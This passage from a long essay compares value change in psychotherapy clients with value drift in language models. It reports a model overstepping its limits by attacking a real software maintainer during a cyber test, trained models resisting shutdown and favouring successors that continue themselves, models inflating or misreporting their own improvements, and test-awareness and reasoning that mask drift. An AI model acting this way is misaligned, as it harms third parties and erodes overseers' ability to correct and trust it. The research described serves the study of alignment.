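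This gives the therapist less room to impose anything, but she still has influence. People care about many things, and an exercise about funerals probably brings out kindness more than a love of winning. Therapists of this school also ask whether a client would still hold a value if nobody else ever knew about it. That is a good way to catch values the client professes only for other people's approval. But a daughter who thinks that honouring her parents includes being seen to honour them may fail the test, even though she has held that value all her life.

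Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist, proposed a different way to tell which values are a client's own. In *Values and the Process of Experiencing* (1967), he noted that people usually report their conclusions about what matters and say little about how they reached them. He wanted to describe the kind of inner process whose results we generally respect. Like Ammann's idea of legitimacy, this would let a therapist help with the process without deciding the result. But the therapist still has to recognize a good process, and she may do so more readily when she likes its result.

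The group test suggested for awakening would also work for these therapies. If the therapies only clarify values, clients' values should differ from one another as much after therapy as before, and each client's values should be no closer to her own therapist's than to other therapists'.

### When the helper judges the result

Kelly's review suggests another interpretation of Rosenthal's study. A therapist who both guides the change and judges whether it is an improvement can mistake a patient's convergence toward the therapist's values for recovery, even when the two are unrelated. This bias can also affect which treatments remain in use.

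Suppose a therapist has a 70% chance of rating a patient as improved if the patient recovers, and a 30% chance if the patient doesn't. Either chance rises by 20 percentage points if the patient has come to share her values. She tries two techniques. With the first, 50% of patients recover and 30% come to share her values. With the second, 45% recover and 60% come to share her values. She will rate 56% of patients as improved after the first technique and 60% after the second. She will honestly conclude that the second is better and teach it to her students, and fewer of their patients will recover than if they had used the first.

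These numbers are invented, but there is evidence of the same kind of problem in meditation research. In the trials that Kreplin and colleagues pooled, compassion rose only when the teacher was one of the study's authors. AI models that grade their own changes are even more closely tied to the result than these teachers were.

The client's own judgment has the usual problem with later approval, because she may now share the therapist's standards. The Korean-American woman who moved out of her parents' house will probably say therapy worked. Her parents would say it didn't, but they wanted her to stay, so they are no more neutral than the therapist.

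Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues ask researchers to combine self-ratings with behavioral measures and reports from people who know the participant, and to compare programs with other activities instead of waiting lists. *Volitional Personality Development* (2026) also lists pressure to conform among the risks of personality change programs. Observers can help detect exaggeration, as they did in the smartphone trial, but the people who know a participant best are often the ones who want her to conform.

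As with joining a church, a record made beforehand is more useful, especially if an outsider who has never met the therapist compares it with the client's life a year later. The lawyer might have written that she wanted to sleep through the night, stop snapping at junior colleagues, and never stop fighting for her clients. An assessor would then have counted the first two changes as successes and her reduced will to fight for clients as a loss, while the lawyer and her therapist might have counted all three as successes.

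Such a list can be wrong too. A father might write that he wants to stop feeling guilty about hitting his son, and a good therapist will try to change that goal instead of helping him reach it. His later agreement with the therapist would be weak evidence for the reasons above, but the assessor can still check whether he has stopped hitting the boy.

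## What language models do when they reflect on their own values

After therapy, an outsider can ask at least two people what changed, but a language model can propose a change to itself, test it and decide whether it was an improvement without anyone else taking part. Stroganov had six models revise their own system prompts this way. A shared core of values persisted through the rewriting, which seems to support the view that core values survive self-directed change. The strength of this evidence depends on where those values came from and whether the prompts affected what the models did.

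### Six models and 54 runs

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one and tested it by holding conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It wrote down what it found, then either adopted the draft as the next version or discarded it. After adopting a version, it left a note explaining the change, and the loop began again. The model could stop at any point by declaring that further changes wouldn't help. Otherwise, the run normally ended after 20 versions.

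Stroganov used three instructions. In "freedom" runs, the model had no goal and could do anything with the tools, including nothing. In "happiness" runs, it had to make itself happier. In "improvement" runs, it had to make itself better and decide what "better" meant. Each model did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Runs in which it stopped | Drafts it discarded | Audit: new version better / old version better / no reliable difference |
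|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not audited |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, mostly within three versions, while GPT-4o stopped in 11% of its runs. The instruction also mattered, though less than the model. Models stopped in 15 of 18 freedom runs, 9 of 18 happiness runs and 7 of 18 improvement runs. Grok-4 stopped in every freedom and happiness run but in no improvement run.

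The Claude models also tested more, with 14 to 18 conversations per version, compared with fewer than three for the two OpenAI models. But careful testing may not be enough for a model to recognize that it has finished. Grok-4 reused old test questions on new versions far more than any other model, and that didn't help it stop. Each condition had only three runs, so one different outcome would change a stopping rate by 33 percentage points, and only the large differences are useful evidence.

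### Where the persistent values came from

Stroganov compared the first and last prompts of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, usually from the first version. Helpfulness fell just short of that threshold because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. A keyword search of the 134 prompts that models wrote in freedom runs found no words related to deception, domination or power-seeking.

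Individual prompts were less stable than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later version dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one had contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its happiness prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter version does not mention helpfulness by name. Sonnet said that values produce behavior by themselves, so instructions for carrying them out are unnecessary, and it found no loss of ability in its own tests.

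The persistence is also less surprising because the same weights wrote every version. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts resembled its own direct answers more than any other model's. The values in the prompts therefore probably came from training. A model that dropped "honesty" in one version could put it back in the next because its weights had not changed, so rewriting is an easier test of whether values persist than training that changes the weights.

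Another reason for caution is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six subjects, also classified the statements in the prompts by value. It may have been more likely to find the values it favors in other models' prompts.

### A hundred and one versions

Stroganov let one run continue to version 101 to see whether GPT-4o would ever stop improving itself, and it was still making changes at that point. The prompt's length had settled at 200 to 300 words, but each new version replaced about 30% of the distinct words. Version 50, for example, kept the eight sections of version 49 and changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering". GPT-4o described this as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 made similar claims after adding "health literacy" to a list.

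Stroganov then audited a sample of the changes. Each audit took a question from the model's own tests and generated two fresh answers, one with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, using the old prompt, picked the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it picked the same answer both times. None of GPT-4o's 20 sampled changes passed.

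GPT-4o could not recognize the improvements it had announced, and must have been choosing by position. A judge that picked at random would have chosen the same answer twice in about half the pairs, and the chance of never doing so in 20 pairs is about one in a million. The changes may have done little or nothing, leaving the answers so similar that a slight preference for one position decided the choice. The preference might also have been strong enough to outweigh real differences. A judge from another company could help to separate these two explanations.

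GPT-5.1 got worse. Its improvement prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, its answers became wordier and vaguer, and in blind comparisons it judged the old version better more than twice as often as the new one. The Claude models did best, but mostly on their first change. They made only six later changes between them, of which two were judged better, two worse and two no different. A self-written prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

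The models have the same problem as therapists who judge their own success, and they seem less aware of it. In 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs, no model considered that one answer might have looked better by luck. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts (96%), so its approval of a draft is almost no evidence of improvement, even before considering the audit.

### Happiness and spiritual language

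The happiness instruction changed the prompts most. Models mentioned the user in 99% of the prompts they wrote in improvement runs but only 31% in happiness runs. The lawyer similarly thought less about her clients while she was looking for peace. The comparison is limited, because Stroganov had told the models to make themselves, not the user, happier, so leaving the user out was a reasonable way to follow the instruction.

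Some models also stopped describing themselves as AI. In an early version of one prompt, GPT-4o acknowledged that an AI has no emotions in the human sense. By the tenth version it had removed every reference to AI, and the run ended with lines such as "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". GPT-4o dropped its AI identity in all three happiness runs, and Gemini 3 Pro replaced its own with a series of characters, such as the Weaver and the Gardener, each criticizing the one before. Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4 kept theirs. In the discussion, Stroganov credits "Claude" in general with keeping it, but by the paper's count Sonnet dropped it in all three runs. Sonnet did so by omission, in an eight-word prompt that doesn't mention what kind of thing is thinking, whereas GPT-4o came to write like a human wellness teacher.

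Anthropic had reported something similar in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the new models' abilities and risks. Its researchers let two copies of Claude talk to each other without giving them a task or subject. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, sometimes in Sanskrit, and some ended in silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss attractor state". It also appeared in about 13% of tests that gave the model a specific, sometimes harmful, task or role.

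This looks a little like awakening, but the weights did not change, and the next conversation started from the same place. Claude probably had a mild leaning towards such themes and a strong tendency to agree, so each copy confirmed and slightly exaggerated what the other had written, and the small leaning became a large one within thirty turns. Lofland and Stark's converts were in a roughly similar position, because they had few outside friends to argue with them.

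Newer models may behave differently. The two Claude models in Stroganov's study came out later in 2025, and when they tried to make themselves happier, they wrote mostly about curiosity, honesty and clarity. GPT-4o ended up with the cosmic language. But these models had a task and a way to finish it, so their prompts are weak evidence about what two copies of a model would discuss without one.

### What models would like to be

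The desires a person wants to have can differ from the ones she has, and the answers that models give may show a similar difference. *Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology* tests this in two models, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. The researcher had another model expand a 200-item personality questionnaire to 5,000 items. Qwen and Gemma answered it honestly as themselves, then as they would want their ideal future selves to answer, on the understanding that the answers would become training data. As a control, they also answered as an ideal AI assistant would.

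Qwen's ideal self was very different from both its description of itself and its ideal assistant, so it wasn't just describing a good assistant. Gemma's description of itself was already close to its ideal self. Some of these ideals were odd. Qwen's ideal self was more anxious than its present one, while people who sign up to change their personalities often hope to worry less. Gemma's ideal self was less altruistic than its ideal assistant.

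The researcher then trained both models on their ideal answers. Qwen's description of itself moved towards its ideal, Gemma's did so inconsistently, and neither model's ideals changed much. Krämer and colleagues found that people's self-descriptions also moved towards their ideals, which stayed the same. But Qwen's change disappeared when it could reason before answering, which suggests that the training taught it to give certain ratings more than it changed its dispositions. The researcher calls the results tentative.

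In 2024 Lucassen and colleagues examined a more worrying possibility, that reflection itself could unsettle a model's goals. Their argument is a more precise version of Herd's story about SuperClaude. An agent on a long task has a stack of goals. For example, it might be testing a function to find a bug, so that it can repair a program for a user. If the bug turns out to be elsewhere, a competent agent stops testing the function. Lucassen and colleagues propose a general rule that an agent should step back whenever rethinking some level of the stack would change what it does next.

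The rule applies even to the agent's top-level goal. Suppose the agent would give up helping the user if it ever examined that goal, but it never has. It will keep the goal while it plans badly. As its planning improves and it follows the rule more closely, it will examine the goal and drop it. On this argument, an agent could lose a value because it had become better at its work, and nobody would have seen a warning in its earlier conduct.

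They tested separately for stepping back and for unstable preferences. For the first, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that don't factor neatly and told them to try factoring first. They interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether they should switch methods, and compared the answers with when the models actually switched. For the second, they looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and measured how strongly reflection pushed the models towards consistency. They concluded that both stepping back, as measured this way, and instability increased with scale and capability. The argument is more valuable than the data, because the trend comes mainly from two models, both long since superseded, and abandoning a method in algebra is very different from abandoning honesty.

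### Low drift from a poor start

Models also have to keep their values when other agents argue with them. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built simulated societies from about 1,200 real respondents to the World Values Survey, a global survey of people's beliefs. A model played each respondent, with that person's background and position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression. The characters argued in pairs about subjects such as the retirement age. After each conversation, the model recorded what had happened and how it might have affected the character's values, then used that record in later conversations.

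| Model | Expressed assigned values in first two conversations | Drifted afterwards | Traditional and survival-minded at the end (10.3% assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

The researchers counted few characters as drifting, but this doesn't mean the characters' values were stable. With Gemini, only about 4% of characters drifted, yet the share who were both traditional and survival-minded rose by 27 percentage points. Most of that change probably happened by the end of the second conversation, before the researchers started counting drift. The studies of people leaving a religion may have missed early changes in the same way.

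The drift figures are probably too low as well, because Atif and colleagues compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two. The average character had only about six conversations, so the baseline made up about a third of the history.

A character's failure to stay traditional shows how weakly a written description can control a model. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o lost a value of its own, because these were assigned roles. In a smaller test with 82 characters, the researchers removed the personal details and left only the values, and GPT-4o expressed the assigned values 71% of the time. Characters instructed to be persuasive were especially likely to depart from their values, perhaps because a model told to persuade uses the arguments it has learned work best. If written values control a model this weakly, the values in Stroganov's prompts may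 have had little effect too.

### Stated values and conduct

Stroganov measured what models wrote about their values but not how they behaved. An incident in July 2026 shows how much the two can differ. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

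Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it believed that, the attack might have resulted from a factual mistake rather than from its values. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

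With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore affected the model's behavior much more than the facts that justified it.

Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three of them.

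The same weights produced the answer and the attack, so this isn't value drift. It is closer to the weak link between values and behavior that van den Berg and colleagues found in people, which they explained partly by people not noticing that a value applies. That explanation fits many of the runs, since the share of attacks that included any explicit reasoning about real harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model.

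It fits less well where Mythos 5 considered the question and got it wrong. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and often inferred that the maintainer was an AI too, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Honest mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

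The replay suggests that asking a model's old and new versions the same question is less useful than it sounds, and that a developer should also give both the same long task.

A model's behavior can also be a misleading guide to its values. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so it might well try an attack if one became easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

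Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, which may mean that their values are better. They also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. If that is why they attacked less, a developer who gave the old and new versions the same test would mistake better test recognition for better values.

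## What training does to a model's values

Stroganov's models changed themselves by writing prompts, and deleting those prompts would have undone the changes. Training is harder to undo because it changes the weights, which affect every later conversation whatever the prompt. To restore the old model, a developer needs a saved copy of its weights.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested the effect of the same harmful medical advice in conversation and in training. The conversation included 100 exchanges written as if the model, Qwen3.5-9B, had already given bad advice in all of them. These exchanges had no measurable effect on how self-interested the model's later answers were, and the model gave no harmful answers to the 194 new medical questions it finished. After training on 6,000 such examples, the share of self-interest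 questions the model answered acceptably was 12 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice. The comparison is uneven because training used 60 times as many examples.

Text given to a model can also change its behavior a great deal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent summarize useful strategies from its past work, then gave it those notes. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Its weights had not changed, so without the notes it would have been the same model as before.

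### From training by people to self-directed training

In ordinary post-training, people choose the examples, decide which answers are better and run the process. Developers can hand each of these jobs to the model. In Absolute-Zero, a method Shao and colleagues tested, a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, also plans its own curriculum by finding the steps that caused its recent failures and practicing them.

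A model can also reward itself by grading the answers it then learns from. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that the standard of judgment can drift along with the model. Finally, a model can edit its own weights directly.

Companies already share development work with their models. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's M2.7 model does 30–50% of the daily work of its own development, such as fixing code and adjusting settings, while researchers set the goals and review the results. Models can therefore direct their own development to different degrees, but in nearly all the experiments so far people still chose what the model should get better at.

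### Which stage sets a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues followed models through ordinary post-training to see when their stances formed. They asked the same 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, at many points during training. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92%.

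Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and it acted quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, its probability of taking a supportive stance rose by 0.15 instead. The data probably explain the difference, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the changes in stance were a side effect.

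Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training on two popular datasets changed the models' stances little. Most of their results support this, but on climate change one method raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, more than training on Alpaca had moved the Llama model on immigration. They think the effect is usually small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in style. So they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with a method called PPO still hardly changed the model's stance on immigration, because PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. DPO, a method that restricts this movement less, shifted the stance by 0.53 towards support. PPO's penalty works a little like goal preservation, except that the developer chooses it, not the model.

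Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models in 2026. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The two sets of models were very similar in how they handled moral dilemmas, how often they gave unsafe answers and how often they cheated on a programming task. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models.

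Early training can also be hard to reverse. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers typical of different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in proportions from 0 to 100%. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly became more one-sided than their training data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed a political leaning. With DPO, balanced data left most of the leaning in place, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. When training included a third method, GRPO, no mixture restored balance for some starting points.

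Models that ended up with similar political leanings differed in how stable those leanings were. When the researchers tried to override them, about 2% of answers changed in models that had leaned Republican since the first stage of training, compared with 10% in models that had started out neutral and become Republican later. A developer who looks only at a model's current answers would miss this difference.

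Liu and colleagues also used these models as teachers for smaller ones. The smaller models learned only from the teachers' work on ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions, but still picked up the teachers' political preferences. A model that writes its own training data might therefore strengthen or preserve a value that nobody could find by reading the data.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

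In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. They didn't instruct it to behave badly, but it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it suggested violence to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on flawed code presented as educational material, so flawed code was not enough by itself. The model may have learned something about the kind of assistant that gives an unsuspecting user dangerous code.

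Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They have since produced it with bad medical advice, with rewards for cheating on programming tasks, and even with examples that each look harmless, such as statements of unusual aesthetic tastes. But it doesn't always occur. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce it in 12 open models, which found it consistently in only two. Kaplan cites another study, in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers in nine open models from 0.07% to 0.68%.

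Some of the disagreement comes from poor measurement. Studies have often used between eight and fifty questions and reported a single score, which also rises if training just makes a model worse at answering. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. They left out questions on the subject of the training and trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no increase in misconduct, so the bad answers in the training data caused most of the increase in the other models.

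Models with the same overall score often misbehaved in different ways. Earlier work that Domingues and colleagues cite found that training on insecure code made models more likely to seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice made them recommend dangerous things. This counts against the idea that narrow training causes one general change from good values to bad ones.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. Some think training strengthens a malicious character that the model could already imitate, while others think the model infers a bad intention from the examples. Kaplan prefers the view that training wears away the good behavior the model learned earlier. That would mean the model has lost something, whereas strengthening a malicious character would mean it has swapped one set of motives for another that it already had available.

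Models' descriptions of themselves seem to reflect at least some of the changes that training makes to their values. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 described themselves as more harmful after bad training and less harmful after corrective training. But the smaller versions still misbehaved more than their improved self-descriptions suggested, so a developer who relied on those descriptions would have overestimated how well the corrective training had worked.

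### Measuring a change of disposition

Kaplan set out to build a test whose errors are known. It measures a model's *dispositions*, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as accepting shutdown or declining resources it doesn't need. The self-interest test has 30 questions, each worded six ways. Each version of a model answers all of them twice. The model doesn't change in between, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. Across 40 versions, the average signed difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the two sets typically differed by about three points. Two of the 40 comparisons wrongly indicated a real change, about as many as chance would produce. A survey of Dutch people in two consecutive years gave a similar estimate of noise for human values.

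Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying how many were subtly harmful to create drift of known strength. Kaplan then tested the model both with and without letting it write out its reasoning before it answered. The table gives the change in the share of self-interest questions the model answered acceptably, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
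|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 point | −15 points |
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
| 90% | −9 points | −36 points |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

With reasoning on, the largest drop in the series was 14 points, when 99% of the data was harmful. With 75% harmful data, the model would have passed a test with reasoning on, even though its weights had clearly changed. A measure of its internal activity related to power-seeking had moved 71% as far as it did with fully harmful data.

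A few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift at that level. The model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of its replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer. Reasoning may have restored the influence of its original safety training. If so, reflection protected the model's older values here, whereas Lucassen and colleagues worried that it would unsettle them.

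Another possible explanation is that training mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason, since the training examples contained no reasoning. Kaplan tested this by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots. The dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, but less than the reasoning did. Both explanations may be partly right, and training on harmful examples that include reasoning would help distinguish them. Kaplan studied only two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so nobody knows how well reasoning hides smaller, accidental changes in larger models.

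### Telling a model what "I" refers to

Training can change what a model protects even when the examples express no values. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on statements about what "I" means when a model uses it. They made five versions of each model and taught each version a different meaning: its weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short answers about when that thing continues and when it ends. They removed any answer that expressed a preference, an intention or a judgment that ending would be bad.

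The next test described a maintainer who proposes to end one of the things that versions of the model had learned to call "I" and keep everything else the same, with no loss of performance. Every version became more likely to refuse when the proposal would end the thing it had itself learned to call "I".

| "I" refers to | Increase in refusals to end it | Would train its successor as its continuation |
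|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 points | 11% |
| Running process | 52 points | 10% |
| Model family | 27 points | 48% |
| Goal | 8 points | 44% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 43% |
| No such training | — | 4% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the training made the models more willing to accept changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so it didn't make them more protective in general. They were also consistent about copies. A model that identified with its weights agreed to be shut down in 74% of answers if an identical copy would take over its work, but in only 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model. For models without this training, the figures were 47% and 58%.

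The models may have protected these things without making the calculation that the goal-preservation argument describes. People often write about not wanting to die, and a model that learns "I end when these weights no longer exist" might apply that idea to its weights. The argument best fits the models that identified with their goals, but their refusals increased the least. Some of them may already have refused often, which would leave less room for an increase.

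Hao and Ho also asked the models to set up a more capable successor. Models without the special training chose a successor that followed the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation of themselves nearly half the time. In another scenario, each version could adjust the successor's training data and, in 67–88% of answers, raised the share that taught its own idea of "I".

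These choices depend a lot on the options. In a third scenario, which had no option to simply follow the operator, models without the special training chose a successor that kept their preferences in 98% of their answers. All the scenarios were hypothetical, with a fixed list of choices, and the researchers trained each version only once. As the replay of the Mythos 5 incident showed, what a model chooses when asked can differ from what it does in the middle of a task. Still, the results suggest that developers who think they are only describing a model to itself may also be giving it something to defend.

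### Training on one's own answers

Gandhi's pills show how small changes could add up to a large one, and something similar has happened to language models. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) began with two models that gave safe answers to each of 20 harmful requests. In the version of the method with the strongest effect, the model answers a request with an extra word attached, such as "Excellent". The researchers then train it to give the same answer without the extra word. The updated model produces the next answer, and the process repeats.

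At first, each model learns only from its own refusals. But after repeated rounds of training, one model's compliance with a wide range of other harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and the other's from 31% to 97%. Praise for the refusals from a simulated user also raised the second model's compliance, to as much as 64%. The researchers think each extra word slightly changes how likely a model is to begin its answer in a certain way, and that repetition amplifies this change. Compliance didn't rise when the added text was "Do not help with my request".

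The figures come from the point in training when compliance was highest, so they describe a bad case. Models trained for long enough started to produce nonsense. Harmless requests chosen at random didn't cause the problem, though the researchers found particular ones that did.

Other experiments found much less compounding. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, contempt for people or a mystical tone. They then trained each new model on text from the previous one. The traits usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of trials, the trait grew in only 12 of 270, and models whose traits grew also tended to become less coherent.

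The main difference may be which model each round started from. In those trials, Roe and colleagues went back to the original model every time and passed on only the text. When they used preference training and continued from the latest weights, the traits often kept growing, and going back to the original mostly stopped this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also continued from the latest weights. The two teams used different methods and measured different things, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits the earlier argument that losses compound when each version starts from the last one. It also gives developers a fairly easy precaution, which is to start each round from the original model.

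Shao and colleagues tested models that had made up their own tasks. All of the models that had generated their own training data became less safe, and safety declined gradually in the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. SEAgent originally refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but later did neither.

This is evidence that self-directed training can damage good behavior, but it is weaker evidence that self-direction caused the damage, because ordinary training can have the same effect. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, a model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after it was trained only on correct medical advice. To isolate the effect of self-direction, researchers would need to compare a model that chose its own tasks with a copy that did the same amount of training on tasks people chose.

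### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a 27-billion-parameter model changed itself without ordinary training. It had access to its weights, its graded answers to math problems and a way to run itself. It found that many of its answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. It then compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, wrote small changes to its weights, and tested the edited version against the original on the same problems.

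The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. The best of the three edits it submitted raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8% by changing one setting in the same way across many layers. Smaller models did badly, and one with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The main results concern accuracy, and none compares the model's values before and after the edit. The researchers had asked the model to reduce unfinished answers without losing accuracy, so it had no reason to check anything else. A small edit could still have side effects. For example, Kaplan's results suggest that an edit that makes a model reason less before answering might expose dispositions that its reasoning had hidden.

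This model rejected its own prompt edits far more often than GPT-4o did. It could tell when an edit had made its results worse because math problems have correct answers, but there is no comparable set of correct answers for values.

### The study that is missing

No study seems to have measured a model's values before and after the model directs its own training. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* notes that experiments on narrow training don't by themselves establish drift across repeated updates. Two studies come close. Shao and colleagues measured refusals and safe behavior rather than values. The other study trained Qwen and Gemma on their own descriptions of their ideal selves, but the researcher chose the questions and ran the training.

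In a proper study, researchers would let a model choose what to learn and how to judge its progress. They would then test its stances and its conduct on long tasks, with reasoning on and off, and compare it with a copy that people had trained. They would also ask the original model beforehand which changes it would accept, because without its answers they could detect a change in its values but not tell whether that change was drift.

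The original model's forecast might be unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models can be trained to predict their own behavior, but that the training also changes the behavior. After this training, one Llama model partly described the model it used to be. Researchers would therefore need to keep an untouched copy of the original and ask that copy which changes would be acceptable.

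## How far evidence about people applies to AI

Unlike AI systems, people can't keep an untouched copy of themselves to consult later. Some of the differences between people and AI systems would make an AI's values less stable than a person's and others would make them more stable, so there is no single correction to apply to the human findings.

| Difference | Likely effect on an AI's values, compared with a person's |
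|---|---|
| Someone can edit its weights directly | Larger and faster changes |
| It has no body | Fewer supports, but also no hunger or ageing to change it |
| It may have no innate wish for approval | More stable goals, though not kinder ones |
| It may have no friends or family to object | Losses are easier to miss |
| Developers can copy, test and restore it | More stability, if the developers want it |
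| It learned from human writing | Changes that look human, whatever causes them |

### Speed and reach

The lawyer couldn't choose what meditation would alter. Any change in her values came through years of small changes in habit and attention. A developer can change a model's weights in an afternoon, which leaves much less time to notice that a value is being lost. But marrying, moving house or growing older can also change a person's values over the years, and nothing similar happens to a model during the edit, so it is easier to tell what caused the model's change.

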